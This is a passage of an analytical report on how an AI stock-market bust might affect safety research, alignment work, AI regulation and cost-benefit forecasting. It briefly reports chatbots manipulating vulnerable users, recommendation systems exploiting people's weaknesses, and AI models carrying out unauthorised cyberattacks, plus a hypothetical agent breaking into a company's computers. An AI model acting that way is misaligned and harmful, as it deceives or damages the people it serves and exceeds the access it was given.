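In another online discussion of an AI crash, a commenter suggested that many laid-off AI researchers could move into safety work, depending on the incentives and on how well their skills transferred. Some skills clearly do transfer, since someone who has trained large models knows a lot about how they fail.

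The incentives are the weaker part of the idea, because safety groups would have to hire these people just as donors were becoming poorer. If each researcher costs $250,000 a year, hiring 200 would cost $50 million a year, which is all that donors would give in a year of the bust in the example above. Google or another surviving company could probably offer better pay.

Armstrong expects a bust to lower the field's status and so put bright young people with technical skills off AI safety. He and the commenter could both be right, since Armstrong is talking about newcomers and the commenter about people who already work in AI. Neither has data on where researchers went after earlier busts.

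A bust might also make people less willing to resign from an AI developer on principle. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and criticised the safety practices of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns in 2024. Both left during a boom, when AI researchers were in great demand. In a bust, an employee who has a mortgage and whose shares have lost most of their value may decide to keep quiet.

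### Alignment research if language models prove a bubble

Armstrong's essay is about the deepest kind of bust, in which language models turn out not to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. He argues that if language models were a quick route to AGI, there would be no bubble, so a bubble would mean researchers have more time before AGI than they feared. He considers this the biggest benefit of a bust.

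A bubble in generative AI does not necessarily mean that the technology is a dead end. Armstrong himself writes that generative AI could transform the economy while its developers still lost money, because free models follow close behind the best ones and keep prices down. A crash caused by cheap competition or high interest rates would be very weak evidence about how far language models can go. Some of his evidence is also out of date. He thought the best models were improving only slowly outside coding and had seen no surge in new products, but Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was seven times its revenue in all of 2025.

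Armstrong's advice on what to work on is useful even to someone who rejects the premise. He would study the harm existing systems do as examples of the general alignment problem. Chatbots have manipulated vulnerable users, and recommendation systems exploit people's weaknesses because they pursue a simple goal, such as keeping people watching, with enormous optimising power. Research on such cases would still be worth doing if the next important kind of AI worked quite differently. He also wants safety researchers to work more closely with the people who study AI's present-day harms, which he sees as smaller versions of the problems a superintelligent system would pose.

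He would then ask why language models had fallen short. People can imagine almost any promising AI system improving itself until it surpasses humans, and they usually discover what prevented this only afterwards. If researchers could identify such obstacles in advance, they would know better which future systems to worry about.

Work that applies only to the inner workings of today's language models would lose the most value, though probably not all of it. People would keep using the models after a crash, and Armstrong thinks alignment researchers could use them as tools. He also expects many funders to move on and journals to lose interest, so the field might have more time but far fewer people to use it.

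## Whether a bust would help or hinder AI regulation

Remmelt Ellen, who bet on an AI crash and lost, had planned to spend his winnings on a campaign to restrict AI companies. In a 2024 forum post, he argued that no time would be better for such a campaign than after a crash, except perhaps after an AI disaster or near miss. Benjamin Todd, who also warned of a crash that year, thought one would probably make AI rules harder to pass for some years, because the issue would seem less urgent.

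### The case for a political opening

Ellen expects a crash to leave AI executives short of money, distracted and less influential. He also expects journalists who used to admire the companies to turn against them, and the public to get angry about the waste. In his view, people with very different complaints could then act together, including environmentalists, the creative industry, exploited workers, whistleblowers, and experts on deepfakes and disinformation. They would need to agree on measures such as limits on computing power, a ban on scraping data, and liability for harmful products, but not on whether AI could one day kill everyone.

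In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Ellen explains why he would rather campaign after a crash than after an accident. Nobody knows when an accident will happen or what it will look like. An accident bad enough to persuade people would mean that AI can already do enormous harm, and investors may respond by funding a supposedly safer version. He also doubts that governments would react sensibly even to a catastrophe.

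His claim that poorer companies have less political influence is the weakest part of the argument, because lobbying is cheap compared with data centres. Elon Musk gave the Republicans nearly $450 million, according to *Democratic victories put billions in AI data center projects at risk*. That is about 0.2 per cent of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta's combined capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026. A company in trouble may also need politicians more than before. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia looked for Democratic lobbyists before Jensen Huang's hearings in Congress.

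A commenter on Ellen's post doubted that the public would be angry. The commenter expected richer companies to buy the failed ones, people to keep using AI, and only investors, who are used to losing money on risky bets, to be upset. Ellen replied that many other people were already outraged, including artists, privacy campaigners, some Christians and families targeted by deepfakes, and that a crash would bring their frustration into the open.

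The dean who wrote about a "good bust" in The Indian Express expects a bust to help mainly by giving institutions time to catch up. He has recorded 103 incidents in which AI caused harm or risked doing so. For about four in five of the harms, existing law could already compensate the victims or deter a repeat. Ellen also wants governments to enforce existing laws. But a bust would make compensation harder to collect, because people who win damages from a bankrupt company have to wait with its other creditors to be paid.

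### The case that warnings would look like hype

Todd worried that after a crash, people who had warned loudly about AI would look like alarmists or as if they had fallen for another bubble. He thought this reaction was likely, though he didn't think it would be rational.

The journalist Kelsey Piper made a similar prediction in her 2024 Vox article *How AI's booms and busts are a distraction*. She imagined the next generation of very expensive models failing to solve the problems that could justify their cost. She thought many people take "AI safety" to mean the claim that superintelligence, AI much more capable than any human, will arrive within a few years. If it didn't arrive, she expected to hear a lot of "it turns out we didn't need AI safety".

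Piper thinks that conclusion would be a mistake. Her argument for safety work is that AI able to reason as well as people is possible and would be very valuable, and that nobody knows how to supervise it. That argument doesn't depend on when such AI arrives. Even Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of today's AI, tends to tell her that superintelligence is possible by some other method. If a company sets out to build something dangerous and fails, she writes, people should be glad of the extra time to work out a policy.

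Her prediction applies to a bust in which the technology disappoints. It applies much less to a credit squeeze now, in late 2026. AI models have already carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorised, so few people could plausibly say that AI had never been able to do harm.

*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a forum post from December 2025, argues that the critics would have a point. Effective altruists had shared investors' optimism about AI, so the end of the bubble should make them re-examine their beliefs, as many did after the collapse of FTX. The post warns that some might instead reinterpret the evidence to show they had been right all along, while others might keep pushing back their predicted dates, as Musk has done with self-driving Teslas.

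Several readers argued that uncertainty justified safety work. The post cited a survey in which 76 per cent of AI experts thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. One reader replied that many of those experts could still think the chance was above 10 per cent, which would be enough to justify the few hundred people and few hundred million dollars a year that the movement could devote to safety work. Another objected that the case for this spending depends on what else the money could do, such as reduce the risk of nuclear war. Somebody else pointed out that a legal pause on AI could do a lot of harm if it stopped AI that would have helped medical researchers and never become dangerous.

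How much a crash should change anyone's mind about how soon AGI will arrive depends on what caused it. One participant noted that if computers couldn't play chess, AGI would clearly be a long way off, but they have played it well for decades and AGI still hasn't arrived. Similarly, if AI couldn't even make money from routine office work, that would be strong evidence against AGI arriving soon. A crash caused by debt or interest rates would be much weaker evidence.

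One reader wanted safety advocates to argue as they did before ChatGPT, when they admitted how uncertain they were but said the work was worth doing anyway. A crash would do little damage to that argument because it doesn't depend on a particular timeline.

### Different rules after a crash

Ellen accepts part of Todd and Piper's case, writing that rules aimed specifically at AGI would be harder to pass after a crash because the public would doubt that AGI was possible. A crash would probably help campaigners who want rules on data, products or working conditions, but hinder those who want rules against a future catastrophe.

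The two kinds of rules partly overlap. A limit on computing power would restrict dangerous models even if legislators passed it to save electricity, but a rule about training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, thinks AI is overrated. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, he complains that even politicians who criticise AI assume it will transform the world. His report *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse a rescue. If his view prevailed after a crash, Congress might pass strict laws on how AI companies borrow and report their profits, but not require anyone to test a model.

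### What the public would blame

If people believe that companies recklessly built something powerful, they will probably want the government to control it, but if they believe that companies exaggerated what AI could do, they will be more interested in punishing fraud and protecting investors. Which belief is more common will depend a lot on whether AI still visibly works. For example, if an AI agent broke into a company's computers during a slump, people would find it hard to dismiss AI as hype.

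So far Americans seem more worried about recklessness. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast". People rarely say this about a technology they think is useless. But share prices were still rising at the time, so the poll doesn't show how a crash would change opinion.

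The public could also blame the regulators. The Reuters report of 5 November in The Straits Times began by saying that the Democratic sweep had "devastated" American shares. If prices keep falling while Congress debates AI laws, the companies can argue that legislators are destroying people's savings. Neither Ellen nor Todd discussed this possibility.

High unemployment might push AI off the political agenda. Ellen himself said, when discussing his bet, that restricting AI companies would be easier without a general crash, because organisers could raise money more easily and working people would be freer to campaign.

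American unemployment was above 9 per cent in July 2010, when President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, a huge reform of banking. In the same week, the Senate's leaders gave up on the House's 2009 bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions. The climate bill had other problems, including opposition from coal states. Still, voters blamed banks for the recession, whereas action on climate change looked like an extra cost. AI regulation could end up in either position. If employers use a recession to replace workers with software, unemployment will probably increase the demand for AI laws. Otherwise, a law against risks that may be years away could easily lose out to help for the unemployed.

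### Rescue terms as leverage

A government that rescues a company can ask for something in return. The 2009 rescue of General Motors and Chrysler is the most encouraging precedent for people who want to regulate AI. That May, carmakers accepted national fuel-economy standards after years of fighting such rules. The rescue can't fully explain this, because Ford and Toyota accepted the standards without taking rescue money. But it would have been awkward for General Motors to fight a government that was keeping it in business.

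The bank rescue is a less encouraging precedent, because ten large banks repaid $68 billion of government money in June 2009 partly to escape limits on executives' pay. Conditions in a rescue contract can end when the company repays the money, so safety rules would last longer if Congress wrote them into law. Those rules might require rescued AI companies to admit outside evaluators, report dangerous incidents, or reserve a fixed share of their computing power for safety research.

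Many Democrats want to rule out a rescue. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) describes a resolution that Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters unveiled on 28 October. The resolution calls for failing AI companies, and financial firms that fail because of their AI investments, to go bankrupt, and for executives who broke the law to face the consequences. Adam Schiff planned a similar resolution in the Senate, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026).

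If Congress kept to these resolutions, it would give up the leverage that a rescue provides. In bankruptcy, the judge's main job is to get creditors their money back, so a developer's models might go to the highest bidder. But the resolutions are not binding, and legislators who say "no bailouts" now would be well placed to demand strict terms if they later changed their minds.

President Trump has shown more interest in supporting the companies than in imposing terms on them. He pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, and the company's value rose by nearly $1 trillion on 23 November. Common Dreams' *'Too Big to Fail'?* (2026) reports that critics saw this as the government's first bailout of the AI industry. Nvidia got no public money, so "bailout" overstates it, but Trump doesn't seem to have asked for safety measures in return.

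*AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reported that Trump was considering government stakes in AI companies. A stake could give officials a say in how a company tests its models, but the government would also lose money whenever a new rule lowered the share price.

### Congress and the states since the midterms

The first AI restrictions of 2026 came during the boom. New York announced a one-year pause on new data centres in July, and AI advocates feared that it would encourage Democrats elsewhere (Long and Webb, 2026, *'I wouldn't call it panic'*). The operator of the Texas power grid stopped approving large new data-centre connections in August, and the state's environmental regulator stopped issuing permits in September. On election day the Nasdaq was still within about 7 per cent of its record, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit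 poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Ellen was right that groups with different complaints could unite against AI companies, but they did so without a crash.

The new governors' powers over data centres can sound greater than they are. The best-known figure comes from *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026), which used a database of projects. Thomas was describing what governors could do, and he warned that the results did not mean the end of the boom, but The Indian Express treated the 41 per cent as capacity that pauses were already "stalling". The forecast in *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), by the research company Rystad Energy, is also much less dramatic than its title.

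| Share | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | Capacity announced for 2027–30 in states that will have Democratic governors | Rystad Energy |
| About 50% | Proposed additions that could face stricter local scrutiny | *Democratic victories put billions in AI data center projects at risk* |
| 41% | Planned capacity that newly elected governors could pause | Thomas |
| About 30% | Additions expected in 2028 that pauses could put at risk | UBS, in The Straits Times |
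| About 2.5% | Additions expected in 2027–30 that a new Texas pause would delay (3 of 121 gigawatts) | Rystad Energy |

The last figure is so low mainly because Rystad Energy counts only the data centres it expects companies to build. Companies have announced 300 gigawatts for 2027 to 2030, and Rystad expects them to build 121. Most pauses affect only projects still waiting for approval, which make up 16 per cent of the capacity Rystad expects. If the pauses lasted another year, they would delay more than 10 gigawatts, and America would have about 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177.

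New rules on who pays for the grid may matter more. From January, Virginia will require large electricity users to commit for 14 years and put up as much as $1.5 million in collateral per megawatt, or $150 million for a 100-megawatt data centre. A hyperscaler can afford that even in a slump, but a neocloud that has lost its lenders probably can't. So the same rules would be more restrictive in a bust.

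Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. According to AP, the leading proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for some companies' systems. Legislators have not agreed on which to pass, or on whether federal law should override state laws. Some incoming House committee chairs are lobbying against a special AI committee because it would take work away from their own committees.

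The bigger obstacle is Trump, who can veto any bill. If every member votes, overriding him takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wei's *The Dilemma Of AI Investment Under The 'Blue Wave'* also concludes that gridlock and the veto limit any immediate federal overhaul.

Limits on chip exports have better prospects because House leaders of both parties want to add them to the annual defence bill. The Commerce Department has already issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in foreign data centres, which would make it harder for them to benefit from a glut. But these measures are mostly a response to the Nvidia scandal and fear of China, not to falling share prices.

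Democrats show little sign of backing away from AI regulation for fear of making the crash worse. Representative Lori Trahan was strengthening her bill on frontier models in November, while AI shares were falling. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would require companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI. It would also leave stricter state laws in force. Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

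There is more evidence of a retreat among people who were already friendly to the industry. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use the law professor Cheryl Block's term "covert bailout" for help that comes through looser rules instead of cash. Their examples include a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November and a White House request on 12 November for limits on companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. Both came after shares fell, but they also cite an exemption for some data-centre debt that regulators signalled in the summer, before the fall. Trump wanted light regulation during the boom too, so the sell-off may have changed little except the arguments for light regulation.

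Texas also lifted its permit pause on 17 November, at the request of the outgoing governor, Greg Abbott. He had lost the election two weeks earlier, which may explain the decision better than share prices do. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new pause from 19 January. If she drops that plan and cites the market as her reason, that would be much better evidence that a sell-off makes politicians cautious.

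Todd and Piper's prediction has not come true yet either. In the first week of December, Senator Bernie Sanders called for AI development to be treated as a national emergency, and he has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. The same week, a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, with a budget of at least $1 million. People were still listening to warnings of catastrophe two months after share prices peaked. But this is a weak test of the prediction, because the technology was still improving and most investment plans were unchanged.

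### Whether expected rules caused the sell-off

Many reports attributed the fall in share prices partly to expected regulation. *Fears about an AI crackdown after midterms sparks a $2 trillion rout* (Nam, 2026) described investors' fear that Congress and the states would crack down on AI and data centres. An analyst quoted in AFP's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) said the elections "really turned the tide". If strict AI laws follow the sell-off, that won't prove that the sell-off caused them, because investors may have sold in expectation of those laws.

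Investors' fears were mostly about construction. Michael O'Rourke of JonesTrading told Reuters that the key theme of the elections was a slower data-centre build-out. Investors may be much less worried about rules on testing frontier models, because such rules would cost little compared with a delayed data centre.

Regulation is also unlikely to explain the whole fall. If Rystad Energy is right that pauses will delay about 2.5 per cent of expected new capacity, a one-day loss of $2.5 trillion looks far too large for the delay to explain. Investors may have expected much stricter rules, or the elections may have given nervous shareholders a reason to sell. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) notes that the selling began soon after the 6 October record and got much worse in the second half of November, as concern about debt grew.

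Share prices and regulation affect each other, so a small change in either could grow. If falling prices weaken the companies politically, as Ellen expects, stricter rules become more likely, and prices fall further. If falling prices frighten politicians, stricter rules become less likely, which limits the fall. Trump regards AI as an engine of the stock market, so he is likely to resist new rules harder as prices fall. Governors' political standing depends less on the stock market and more on voters' electricity bills.

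### Laws that followed earlier crashes

After each of the last three great American crashes, Congress passed major laws, but at very different speeds.

| Crash | Main laws | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | Securities Act and Glass-Steagall banking law (1933), Securities Exchange Act (1934) | About three and a half years from the crash to the first law |
| Dot-com crash, 2000–02 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts and audits (2002) | Over two years from the peak, but eight months from the bankruptcy of the energy company Enron |
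| Financial crisis, 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act on banks and consumer finance (2010) | 22 months from the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers |

It took more than falling prices to bring about new financial laws after the crashes of 1929 and 2000. The laws of the 1930s came only after Franklin Roosevelt had replaced Herbert Hoover as president and Senate hearings had exposed bankers' misconduct. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act almost unanimously a month after the telecoms company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud. If the reported investigation into Nvidia's accounting found wrongdoing, it could therefore matter more for regulation than another fall in the company's shares.

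These laws dealt mainly with finance. Sarbanes-Oxley changed how companies audit their accounts but did not regulate the internet. If Congress followed that pattern after an AI bust, it would regulate circular deals and off-balance-sheet leases, and developers could keep training models much as before.

Electricity, one of the great boom industries of the 1920s, is a partial exception. Speculators had built pyramids of companies that owned other companies that owned power stations, and several collapsed after 1929. In 1935 Congress passed a law to break them up and gave a federal commission power over electricity sales between states. But Wisconsin and New York had set up state commissions in 1907, while the industry was growing fast, although the Indian Express says it took a slowdown for electricity regulators to emerge. The crash mostly helped Congress extend regulation that the states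 had already begun.

Democrats had about as many House seats when they passed Dodd-Frank as they will have in January, but they also had a president who wanted to sign it. If an AI law passed 22 months after the October 2026 record, that would be August 2028, when Trump will still be president. Congress loosened parts of Dodd-Frank in 2018, once the crisis had faded from memory.

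## Weighing harms against benefits

The effects of an AI bust are measured in different units. A crash that wiped out $20 trillion of share value might cost the United States around 2 per cent of a year's output, a two-year collapse in investment might delay AI by about a year, and either could leave safety researchers short of money. Adding these up requires judging how large each effect is and how much it matters. It helps to make the two judgments separately, because people who disagree about how much an effect matters can often still agree about its size.

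### A table of scenarios and effects

One way to start is with a table that has a row for each kind of bust and a column for each effect. Each cell gives the effect's direction, its rough size and, in brackets, a level of confidence. A minus sign means less of whatever the column measures, whether or not that is welcome. Slower AI development, for example, would please someone who fears the technology but not someone waiting for a drug that AI might help to find.

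| Scenario | Economic output | Speed of AI progress | Safety work | AI regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices fall, building continues | − small to medium (medium) | No change (medium) | − medium (medium) | Unclear (low) |
| Lenders withdraw | − medium, perhaps large (low) | − small to medium (medium) | − medium (low) | + for finance, unclear for safety (low) |
| Hyperscalers cut spending for two years | − medium (medium) | − about a year (medium) | − at first, perhaps + later (low) | Unclear (low) |
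| One frontier developer fails | − small (medium) | − small (low) | Depends on the buyer (low) | Unclear (low) |
| AI itself disappoints | − medium to large (low) | − small, beyond the slowdown that caused the bust (medium) | − large (low) | + for products and fraud, − for catastrophes (low) |

These are rough judgements, and other people would fill in some cells differently. The next steps are to give each row a probability and each column a weight. One kind of bust can set off another, so a bust that starts with lenders and ends with the hyperscalers cutting spending should go in the row for its most serious stage.

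Weighing harms against benefits can easily count the same effect twice. Slower AI development, better safety work and stricter regulation matter partly because they change the chance of a catastrophe, so it is safer to combine them into one estimate of that chance than to score each separately. Share losses can also be double-counted. If people spend less because their shares have fallen, the lost output already includes that damage. Adding the $20 trillion in share losses would overstate the harm, especially as later buyers get the same shares for less.

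Each cell also needs a baseline of what would have happened without the bust. The boom would probably have ended anyway. If AI shares would otherwise have crashed two years later, after companies had borrowed far more, an early bust might reduce the total damage.

The next three calculations use invented numbers. They illustrate problems that arise when filling in the table and are not estimates of anything.

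### When a bust is only a sign of weak AI

Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that AI is weak, meaning that current methods won't lead to anything very powerful, and a 60 per cent chance that it is strong. Investors are more likely to lose faith in weak AI, so suppose the chance of a bust is 70 per cent if AI is weak and 20 per cent if it is strong. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent if AI is weak and 10 per cent if it is strong, whether or not there is a bust.

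| | Bust | No bust |
|---|---|---|
| AI is weak | 28% | 12% |
| AI is strong | 12% | 48% |
| Total | 40% | 60% |

If a bust happens, the chance that AI is weak is 28 out of 40, or 70 per cent. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 per cent. If no bust happens, the chance that AI is weak is 12 out of 60, or 20 per cent, and the risk is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2 per cent.

The risk is less than half as high after a bust as without one, although the bust doesn't change the risk and is only a sign that AI was weak all along. This comparison could make even a harmful bust look good. If the bust added one percentage point of risk in every world, the risk would be 4.7 per cent with a bust and 8.2 per cent without, and a careless forecaster would welcome the bust even though it had made everybody less safe.

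The remedy is to compare only worlds of the same kind, weak or strong. In the original example, the difference then disappears. This is hard in practice because nobody knows which kind of world we live in, but knowing what caused a bust helps. If the cause was a rise in interest rates rather than a failure of the technology, any later change in risk is more likely to have come from the bust itself.

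### A total that changes sign

Now suppose AI shares have crashed and nobody knows what will follow. There is a 50 per cent chance that companies keep building, a 35 per cent chance that investment collapses for two years, and a 15 per cent chance that it collapses for much longer. A forecaster thinks these outcomes would change the risk of catastrophe by +0.1, −0.4 and −1.0 percentage points. The average change is

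0.5 × 0.1 + 0.35 × (−0.4) + 0.15 × (−1.0) = −0.24 points

so the crash makes the world slightly safer. A second forecaster agrees with all of this except the −0.4. She expects developers that are short of money to cut testing and release models early, and puts the effect of a two-year collapse at +0.5. Her total is about +0.08 points, so the crash makes the world slightly more dangerous.

Both forecasters could be reasonable, because there is very little evidence on how developers treat safety when money runs out. With the other figures fixed, the total is zero when a two-year collapse raises the risk by about 0.29 points. It would be more useful for the forecasters to look for evidence on whether the effect is above or below that than to argue about the total.

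They could also report how likely the sign is to be wrong. If each of the first forecaster's three effects has a standard deviation of half a point, and the errors are independent, the crash still has a little over a one in five chance of increasing risk. Saying that the crash probably reduces risk, with a one in five chance that it increases it, is a fairer summary than "−0.24".

### How much risk would offset a recession

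The last calculation compares money with lives. Regulators already do this when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. The American government generally uses about $10 million, according to a Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) article on the work of the economist Charles Jones. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of one death is worth $100,000.

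Suppose a bust costs the United States $1.5 trillion in lost output, roughly what a $20 trillion fall in share values might cost over two or three years. At $13 million per life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $4,420 trillion. The bust would therefore break even if it reduced the risk of human extinction by about 0.034 percentage points ($1.5 trillion divided by $4,420 trillion), or one chance in 3,000. At $10 million per life, the reduction would have to be 0.044 points.

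Such a low threshold makes the economic estimate almost irrelevant. At $13 million per life, the first forecaster's −0.24 points would be worth more than $10 trillion, seven times the cost of the bust. The second forecaster's +0.08 would add over $3 trillion to that cost. A better estimate of the bust's $1.5 trillion cost could therefore leave the verdict unchanged, because the verdict depends on a guess about a tiny probability.

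Sceptics reject such sums mainly because nobody can measure whether a bust changes the risk of extinction by 0.03 points, or even in which direction. If a guess that small can justify a recession, an opposing guess of the same size can cancel the justification. Somebody could claim that a poorer and angrier world would be 0.03 points more likely to destroy itself in a nuclear war, and nobody could refute that either.

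Sceptics can also object to the dollar value placed on a life. The extra few thousand dollars people want for taking a slightly dangerous job doesn't show what they would pay to prevent the end of humanity. The total of $4,420 trillion is also over 130 times America's annual output, so nobody could ever pay it. A defender can reply that the calculation requires only about $4,400 per person to avoid a one-in-3,000 risk, and people do make choices of that size.

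But people's actual choices may imply a much lower value per life. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output during the Covid pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. In today's economy, that is about $1.3 million per life, assuming the measures removed the whole risk. At that value, a $1.5 trillion bust would have to reduce extinction risk by about 0.34 percentage points to break even, ten times the earlier figure. Covid mostly killed old people, so a lower value per life may have been reasonable, but the break-even figure still depends heavily on which estimate is used.

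Jones uses his figures to argue for spending on safety, not for a bust. The published version of his paper (Jones, 2025) concludes that in most of the cases he models, it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of output a year to reduce the risk from AI, even if future generations are given no weight. How much is justified depends on how well the spending works, and a bust does badly on that test because it would cost an enormous amount, much of it borne by people who have nothing to do with AI. The money lost in a recession could not be redirected to safety research, but people with time to campaign for a bust could campaign for that research instead.

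### Paired conditional questions

Forecasters' standard way to deal with an event that could be good or bad is to ask the same question twice. They might ask for the chance that an AI system causes at least 1,000 deaths by 2035 if the hyperscalers cut their capital expenditure by 30 per cent before the end of 2028, and then for the same chance if the companies don't. Once it is clear what the companies did, the organisers cancel the version whose condition wasn't met and score the other in 2035.

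The gap between the two answers is a forecast of how worlds with a bust differ from worlds without one. As the example of weak and strong AI showed, this can be very different from the effect of the bust. A better pair of questions would use narrower conditions, comparing busts that begin while test scores are still rising with a continued boom in which scores were rising at the same point. The scores have to come from before the bust because a bust can itself slow progress, and holding later progress fixed would remove the effect we want to measure.

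People also contradict themselves when they answer such questions. Suppose somebody puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent, the chance of a bust at 50 per cent and the risk of catastrophe after a bust at 12 per cent. The last two figures imply a 6 per cent chance of a bust followed by a catastrophe, which is higher than the 5 per cent given for a catastrophe of any kind. Multiplying the chance of a condition (here, a bust) by the risk under that condition reveals the mistake, because the result can't exceed the overall risk.

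### Conditional trees

A conditional tree puts several of these questions in order. Each branch is a possible event, with a probability that depends on the branches before it, and each path ends with a probability for the outcome of interest. In a tree for an AI bust, the first branch might be whether AI is still improving quickly, the second whether investment collapses, and the third whether developers cut their safety teams. Forecasters could then judge a bust helpful on one path and harmful on another, instead of averaging the two effects at the start.

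The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, tested the method on the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe interviews of about an hour each with 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of short-term predictions. They asked which earlier events would most change each person's estimate of the risk, then turned the answers into 75 questions that could eventually be settled.

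They then measured how informative the questions were. An event that would change a forecast a lot is not very informative if it will almost certainly never happen, so the measure takes the average change over both possible answers:

value of information = P(c) × D[P(U|c), P(U)] + P(not c) × D[P(U|not c), P(U)]

Here c is the event and U the final outcome, in this case extinction. P(U|c) is the chance of U if c happens. D measures the distance between the new forecast p and the old forecast q:

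D[p, q] = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The result is largest when the answer to the question would show for certain whether U will happen. Dividing the result by that maximum gives the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about U that the answer would remove on average.

In the invented example of weak and strong AI, the overall risk is 6.4 per cent, and learning whether a bust happened would remove about 1.8 per cent of the uncertainty. That is a small share, but only two of the questions that the superforecasters rated removed more. McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the links in their trees to be causal, and their measure doesn't distinguish causes from symptoms. A bust can therefore be among the most informative events available and still have no effect on the risk.

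Eight superforecasters took part in the main comparison. On average, they found the interview questions that would be settled by 2030 nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on forecasting sites. Some advantage was to be expected, because those sites weren't trying to write informative questions. With so few people, a single answer could also greatly affect the results. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut many people out of things like voting, bank accounts or housing. It ranked so high largely because one superforecaster, who gave this only a 0.5 per cent chance, said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

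The question closest to an AI bust was whether revenue from deep learning, the technology behind today's AI, would at least double every two years until 2030. If it did, the superforecasters multiplied their estimates of the chance of extinction by 2.5 on average, and the experts by 1.2. Traders on a prediction market reproduced by Mantic also priced extinction higher if revenue kept doubling, but market prices are poor evidence on extinction because nobody could collect a winning bet on it.

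Both groups' answers are consistent with a bust being associated with lower risk. They are weak evidence that a bust would reduce risk, because more powerful AI would probably make revenue grow faster. Revenue could also miss the target without a bust, for example by growing 30 per cent a year. Only seven superforecasters and five experts answered the question.

The break-even sum depends more on the groups' initial estimates of extinction risk than on their answers to this question. On average, the superforecasters put that risk at 0.25 per cent and the experts put it at 16.8 per cent. To offset a $1.5 trillion loss, at $13 million per life, a bust would have to remove about a seventh of the risk the superforecasters estimated, but only about a five-hundredth of the experts' figure. Two people could therefore agree on what a bust would do to AI companies and still disagree about whether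 it was worth the loss.

Anyone can try the exercise, because Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put the main question online, along with four of the most informative earlier questions and a conditional pair for each. But nobody yet knows whether conditional forecasts this far ahead are accurate, because most research on accuracy covers forecasts up to two years ahead, and the first of these questions won't be settled until 2030.

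### What a delay would cost

If AI would cure diseases or make people much richer, delaying it also harms people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped bring the dangers of advanced AI to public attention, now argues that waiting could be more dangerous than it looks. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

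His simplest calculation assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average. If everybody had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Suppose x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Building it then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

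This compares building superintelligence now with never building it, whereas a bust would only delay it. Bostrom's fuller model, which assumes that safety research gradually lowers the risk, is used to calculate how long people should wait. If the risk starts low, it is usually best not to wait at all. Otherwise the best wait is typically a few years, and longer only if the risk starts very high and falls slowly. A short wait is enough if safety research is very fast, and waiting achieves little if it is very slow.

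His death count allows a rough estimate of the harm from a delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 57 million people die in 11 months, or 0.7 per cent of the world's population. If superintelligence would have ended almost all deaths, an 11-month delay would have to lower the chance that AI kills everyone by about 0.7 percentage points to save more lives than were lost by waiting. That is 20 times the break-even figure for the recession. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, the figure falls to 0.07 points. So for anyone who expects major medical advances from AI, the recession is the smaller part of the harm from a bust.

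A bust may also come at the wrong time. In many cases, Bostrom prefers to develop the technology quickly, then pause briefly just before full deployment so that safety researchers can test the finished system. A bust slows development whenever the money runs out. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, which is a concern with a bust because nobody plans it.

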